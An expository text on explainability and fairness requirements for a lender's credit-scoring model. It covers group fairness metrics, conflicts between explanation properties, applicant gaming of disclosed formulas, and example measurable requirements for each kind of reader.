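A surrogate's average agreement with a model can hide differences between groups. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the lender's model on 920 of 1,000 refusals, as in the earlier faithfulness test, and 200 of the refused applicants belong to a minority. If 60 of the 80 disagreements concern the minority, then 30% of refused minority applicants receive reasons from a surrogate that would have approved them, compared with 2.5% of other refused applicants. Minority applicants would find it harder to dispute a refusal even if the model refused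 good borrowers at the same rate in both groups.

Explanations can be equally faithful for every group and still be less useful to one of them. Popoola and Sheppard use the term "epistemic fairness" to mean that every group is equally able to understand explanations and act on them, and say that no existing metric measures it. A letter in complicated English might be accurate for everyone but much less helpful to recent immigrants who are still learning English. Advice can also be more expensive for one group to follow. If refused applicants in group A typically need to pay off £200 of debt and those in group B need to pay off £2,000, the advice is true for both groups, but far fewer people in group B can follow it.

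The lender can find many of these problems by reporting the results of its existing tests separately for each group. It should compare how often the stated reasons are faithful, how well people understand their letters, and how many refused applicants later make the suggested change and get a loan. If the reasons differ because the model treats the groups differently, the lender should change the model rather than the letters.

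### An order of checks

The lender should choose its criterion before anyone calculates the results. Otherwise, the postcode lender could advertise that approved borrowers repay equally often in both groups and never mention the good borrowers it refuses. Equal opportunity makes sense if the main worry is that people who would repay can't get loans. Demographic parity makes more sense if past discrimination has made one group less able to repay. Predictive parity makes more sense if approval should mean the same risk for everyone. The law may also require a particular test.

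The next step is to test outcomes, which requires data that lenders often lack. Goyal and colleagues had to invent the genders in their loan records because US lenders aren't allowed to consider gender when they make loans. An auditor may therefore have to collect this information separately and keep it away from the people and models that make decisions. Equal opportunity is particularly hard to measure, because a lender doesn't normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see whether they repay. The test also needs enough cases, since a difference of four percentage points between two groups of 100 could easily be due to chance.

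The lender should use explanations to look for causes only after measuring outcomes. If good borrowers in group B are refused loans more often than those in other groups, a faithful explanation of the whole model can show which inputs lower their scores most, and the lender can compare how common those inputs are in each group. The lender should treat the result as a hypothesis and test it by changing the model and measuring outcomes again.

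Suppose the postcode lender tries a rule based on missed payments. The new rule approves 70 people in group A, of whom 63 would repay, and 58 in group B, of whom 52 would repay. The lender now approves 75% of the people who would repay in each group, and about 90% of the approved people in each group still repay. Group B's approval rate is 0.83 times group A's, which also passes the four-fifths test. The rule still fails equalised odds, because it approves 44% of the people who would default in group A and 19% in group B.

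## Writing a requirement when the properties conflict

The lender may find that no explanation passes all of its tests. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, consider four properties: faithfulness, stability for similar applicants, similar weights for related inputs, and simplicity. They note that an explanation cannot maximise all four unless the model is linear, as the points formula is. If the lender uses boosted trees, it has to decide which property to compromise on.

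Which property to prioritize depends partly on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite experiments in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but answered what-if questions better with stable ones. Explanations can also slow software down, weaken its security and raise development costs, according to a literature review described in *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025).

### Completeness and brevity

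A short refusal notice needs a rule for choosing which reasons to include. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a rule that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for American refusal notices. Like SHAP, the rule divides a difference in scores among the inputs, but the difference is between the applicant's score and that of an approved profile. The notice lists the inputs with the largest shares.

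In their example, late payments add 3 points to an applicant's risk score and recent credit applications add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points, but only if the applicant has both. The rule splits those 4 points equally between the two inputs, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. But if the credit-use figure is wrong, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either named input. The notice gives the applicant no reason to check that figure.

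The lender could instead rank inputs by the effect of changing each one alone, but this fails when two inputs are bad and either one is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues find that the law and the purposes of the notices don't settle which rule is right.

They do find good reason to compare applicants with people near the pass mark, because this shows where an application fell short. But Dana's postcode counts in her favour when she is compared with that group, so her letter would leave it out, even though she may want to dispute it. The lender should therefore list every input and use the ranking only to decide which ones to discuss first.

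### Stability and faithfulness

An explanation can vary from run to run because the method that produces it uses random samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same models and applicants, drawing 100 people for comparison each time. For a neural network trained on a large set of credit records, the most important input differed between two runs 42.9% of the time.

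Summarising the comparison group into clusters made the runs agree much more often, so a lender that tested only stability would have chosen the clusters. But clustering also changed the explanations. For a decision tree, 89% of the clustered explanations had a top three that differed substantially from a reference calculation using all the training data, compared with 6% of the explanations that used random samples.

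The lender's model has only four inputs, so the lender can avoid the problem by calculating SHAP values exactly. There are only 16 combinations of inputs to reveal or hide, and the lender can compare against all its past applicants.

An explanation can also be unstable because the model is. Suppose the boosted trees take off 12 points as soon as debts pass £3,000. Two otherwise identical applicants who owe £2,990 and £3,010 should then get different explanations, because the model treats them differently. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) points out that such instability can be a failure or a desirable feature, depending on what the user needs. Smoothing the explanations would hide the jump from an applicant who could easily pay off £10. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that minimising sensitivity, taken to the extreme, produces the same trivial explanation for everyone.

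*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that stable explanations should help reveal a model's true reasoning. That is plausible when the explanation method is what makes explanations unstable. When the model is the cause, the lender should report the jump and change the model if it can't defend the jump.

Combining the two properties into one score makes the conflict harder to see. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes a "Trust Score", a weighted average of stability and faithfulness. Suppose the weights are equal and the lender gives everyone the same reason, which scores 1 for stability and 0.4 for faithfulness, an average of 0.7. An explanation that scores 0.5 for stability and 0.8 for faithfulness averages 0.65, so it ranks lower despite being more faithful. A separate pass mark for each property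 would prevent high stability from making up for low faithfulness.

### Faithfulness and what readers already believe

Suppose the trees score people with no debts slightly below people with small debts, because someone who has never borrowed has no record of repaying. A loan officer who believes that having no debt is always good will think a faithful explanation is mistaken. If the lender left debt out of the explanation, the officer would be happier but couldn't question the pattern.

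Faithfulness should take priority here, because an explanation that only repeats what readers already believe can't reveal an error like the asthma rule. The lender should check the repayment records because the explanation surprised the officer. If the pattern is real, the lender can add a sentence explaining it. Otherwise, the model needs to be fixed.

Unstable explanation methods also make it easier for a company to hide a model's bias behind pleasing explanations, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) warns.

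### Disclosure and its costs

#### Gaming

If the lender publishes its formula, applicants may try to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) calls this gaming and distinguishes it from using the same information to become a better borrower. Dana would be gaming the score if she gave her aunt's address to get a better postcode band, whereas paying off £200 would improve her finances.

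Keeping a system's workings secret doesn't prevent people from gaming it. The credit-scoring company FICO keeps its exact formula secret partly to prevent gaming, according to *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020). Yet Americans can pay a "credit repair" company to add them, in name only, to a stranger's well-kept credit card account. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) cites an estimate that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a better credit category.

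In an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured how disclosing a model's decision rule affects its performance. A phone app paid people if their phone use made them look like, for example, a high earner. Telling people the rule reduced the performance of standard models by 23% on average. The loss was about 8% for a model that accounted for how easily people could fake each behaviour.

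The loss would probably be smaller for the lender, because a missed payment in a credit file is much harder to fake than a pattern of text messages. Postcode is the easiest of the lender's four inputs to fake, which is another reason to drop it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) also reports that real improvements, such as paying on time, typically raise credit scores much more than manipulation does.

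#### Trade secrets and privacy

Cofone and Strandburg argue that companies can use the risk of gaming, or a claim to a trade secret, to hide a bad model. They would first require companies to disclose error rates for each group, which are of little use to competitors and dishonest applicants. Large gaps between groups would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the company would have to rebut it. This is a sensible test of a secrecy claim, because a lender with a good model loses little by publishing its error rates.

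Privacy also limits disclosure, because an explanation may contain information about other people. A list of similar past borrowers could show Dana a neighbour's debts, even without names, if few people in her postcode have applied. The lender can use invented cases or group averages instead.

### Which conflicts separate explanations can settle

Some of these conflicts exist only because the lender wants one explanation for everyone. The lender can instead give Dana a one-page letter and the auditor a report on the whole model. It can also show the auditor the formula under a duty of confidentiality, so that competitors don't see it.

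Other conflicts remain because one reader needs both properties. Dana, for example, wants a short letter that mentions everything she might dispute. If the model's output jumps at £3,000 of debt, a faithful explanation of it will be unstable whoever reads it. Gaming also remains a problem, because the person with the best claim to know the rule could also exploit it.

Applicants can also share their letters. The points formula has five unknown numbers, the starting 100 and four weights. If each letter states the applicant's score and inputs, five applicants whose finances differ enough could work out the formula. The lender should therefore assume that the formula will become public, and choose inputs that would still work if it did.

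### Deciding what to work on first

Zhang and colleagues, who classified the aims of explainable AI along three axes, also propose a method for turning those aims into tasks. It has three steps:

1. Draw the properties as a graph, with arrows to show which depend on which. An arrow from faithfulness to contestability, for example, means that Dana can't properly dispute a reason unless it is the real one.
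2. Judge which properties are achievable now, by asking whether each has a clear definition, a formal expression, a working algorithm and a way to measure it. Some will need a new mechanism, and others will have to wait for the properties they depend on.
3. Turn the missing mechanisms into tasks, and give each task to the people with the right expertise.

For example, a successful dispute depends on stored data, a true reason, Dana's understanding of that reason, and a reviewer who can change the decision. The lender can already test the first three. If no reviewer can change the decision, the lender needs to appoint one who can, because a better explanation won't fix that.

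Zhang and colleagues apply the method to human oversight, where a person must step in to prevent harm, and to the legal audit of a system before it goes on the market.

| | Human oversight | Legal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Final goals | Responsibility and good performance | Legal compliance and informed consent |
| Timing | While the system runs | Before approval, often across several organisations |
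| What the goals depend on | Mostly properties of explanations, such as faithfulness and timeliness | Properties of the AI system, such as fairness and privacy, which an auditor must be able to discover and understand |
| Role of safety and security | Preventing harm | Something the auditor needs to know about |
| Main gaps | Explanations that show causes in order of time, and methods that work together | Minimum legal standards, and ways for explanations to show properties other than fairness |

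Both graphs rest on the authors' judgement, as they acknowledge, and other experts might draw them differently. Some of the arrows are doubtful. The oversight graph makes the robustness of an AI system depend on the robustness of its explanations, but a system can be robust without any explanations. The audit graph treats understanding as necessary for establishing fairness. This may be true for an auditor who has only explanations to work with, but ProPublica found unequal error rates in COMPAS without knowing its formula. The method is still useful for finding a missing step if the lender checks each arrow against its own case.

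### What teams find hard

Requirements engineering is the part of software development where people decide what a system must do and how to check that it does. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, watched eight practitioners at Daimler Truck write explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions, they drifted towards familiar topics like performance and safety. In their written requirements, explainability overlapped with transparency and fairness, and they were unsure how to make explainability measurable.

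These problems continued in the final checks, where participants often discussed the wording of a requirement instead of whether an explanation would help anyone. They also struggled with legal terms and with the tension between transparency and confidentiality, and had no lawyer to consult. The results are preliminary and come from one company, but they suggest that a team should agree on a reader and a purpose before writing anything. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) includes both in its definition of an explanation, along with the context.

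Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) offer more practical help in *From Quality Properties to Practice*. They surveyed 20 practitioners and produced a guideline under which each requirement should cover one aspect, include measurable criteria, and state who acts, when, how and with what result. One requirement that failed this standard was for explanations that would make an app's interface "easier to understand". It didn't specify which parts were confusing or how to check for improvement.

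A writing tool based on the guideline and a small language model cut the average writing time by 23.5%, but developers did not rate the results significantly better. The guideline leaves out correctness, because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement reflects what people need.

### Rewriting a vague claim

"Our lending model is transparent, explainable and fair" names no reader and no test. The lender could replace it with separate statements:

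- *Transparent*: within 30 days of refusing an application, the lender sends the applicant every input the model used, the value it recorded and where the value came from.
- *Explainable*: before the lender sends a refusal letter, it reruns the model and confirms that every reason in the letter is true.
- *Fair*: each year, among applicants who would repay, the approval rates of any two ethnic groups differ by no more than five percentage points.

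The numbers are illustrative. Thirty days matches the usual American deadline for refusal notices. The lender can require every reason to be true because a computer can check each letter before it goes out. The five-point limit allows for chance. With 1,000 good borrowers in each group and approval rates of about 80%, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 3.5 points only about one time in 20. The lender would need more cases if it had to estimate repayment from a small sample of the people it would normally refuse.

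An American lender can't rely on Regulation B for its fairness statement. Shanklin and colleagues note that a 2026 rule removed the regulation's effects test, which covered practices that disproportionately harm one group without intent to discriminate. The ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic remains.

### The lender's requirement

The three statements apply whoever reads the explanation. The table adds what each reader needs, again with illustrative pass marks.

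| Reader | Purpose | Property | Measure | Pass mark (illustrative) | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Dispute a refusal | Comprehensibility | Test readers look for one wrong entry planted in a letter about a fictional applicant whose details they know | 80 of 100 find it | Readers call the letter clear but miss the entry |
| Loan officer | Notice wrong recommendations | Warranted trust | Cost of decisions on old applications with planted errors, with and without explanations | At least 10% lower with explanations | Officers accept more recommendations, right and wrong alike |
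| Auditor | Check what the model uses | Completeness | Change inputs, singly and in pairs, in 10,000 applications and compare the effects with the lender's report | The report covers every input or pair that changes at least 1 decision in 1,000 | Decisions change for a reason missing from the report |
| Investigator | Reconstruct a past decision | Reproducibility | Rerun 100 randomly chosen past decisions from stored records | All 100 give the original score | A score differs, or the old model is missing |

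The pass mark for applicants is 80 because some people will skim any letter, and the lender can offer help by phone to anyone who doesn't understand it. If a letter that lists every input fails this test, the lender should redesign it or remove inputs from the model. Leaving out reasons would make the letter easier to read but the decision harder to dispute.

The officers' pass mark uses the five-to-one weighting from the earlier example. Explanations take time to read, so they should lower the weighted total by enough to justify that time. In that example, the total would have had to fall from 56 to about 50, but it rose to 84, so the screen would fail.

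The auditor's test should reveal about ten changed decisions for an input that affects 1 in 1,000, so the auditor is very unlikely to miss it. The auditor needs to change inputs in pairs as well because, if a penalty applies when either of two inputs is bad, changing only one may not remove it. Four inputs form only six pairs, but 500 would form 124,750, and the auditor would have to choose which to test.

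The investigator's mark is strict because the same trees and the same data should always give the same score, so a single mismatch means a record is wrong or incomplete. If all 100 match, the lender can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of its records have this problem. For a language-model agent, whose answers vary, the lender would have to set a range of acceptable results. The stored applications are also a privacy risk, so the lender should restrict access to them and delete them when the retention period ends.
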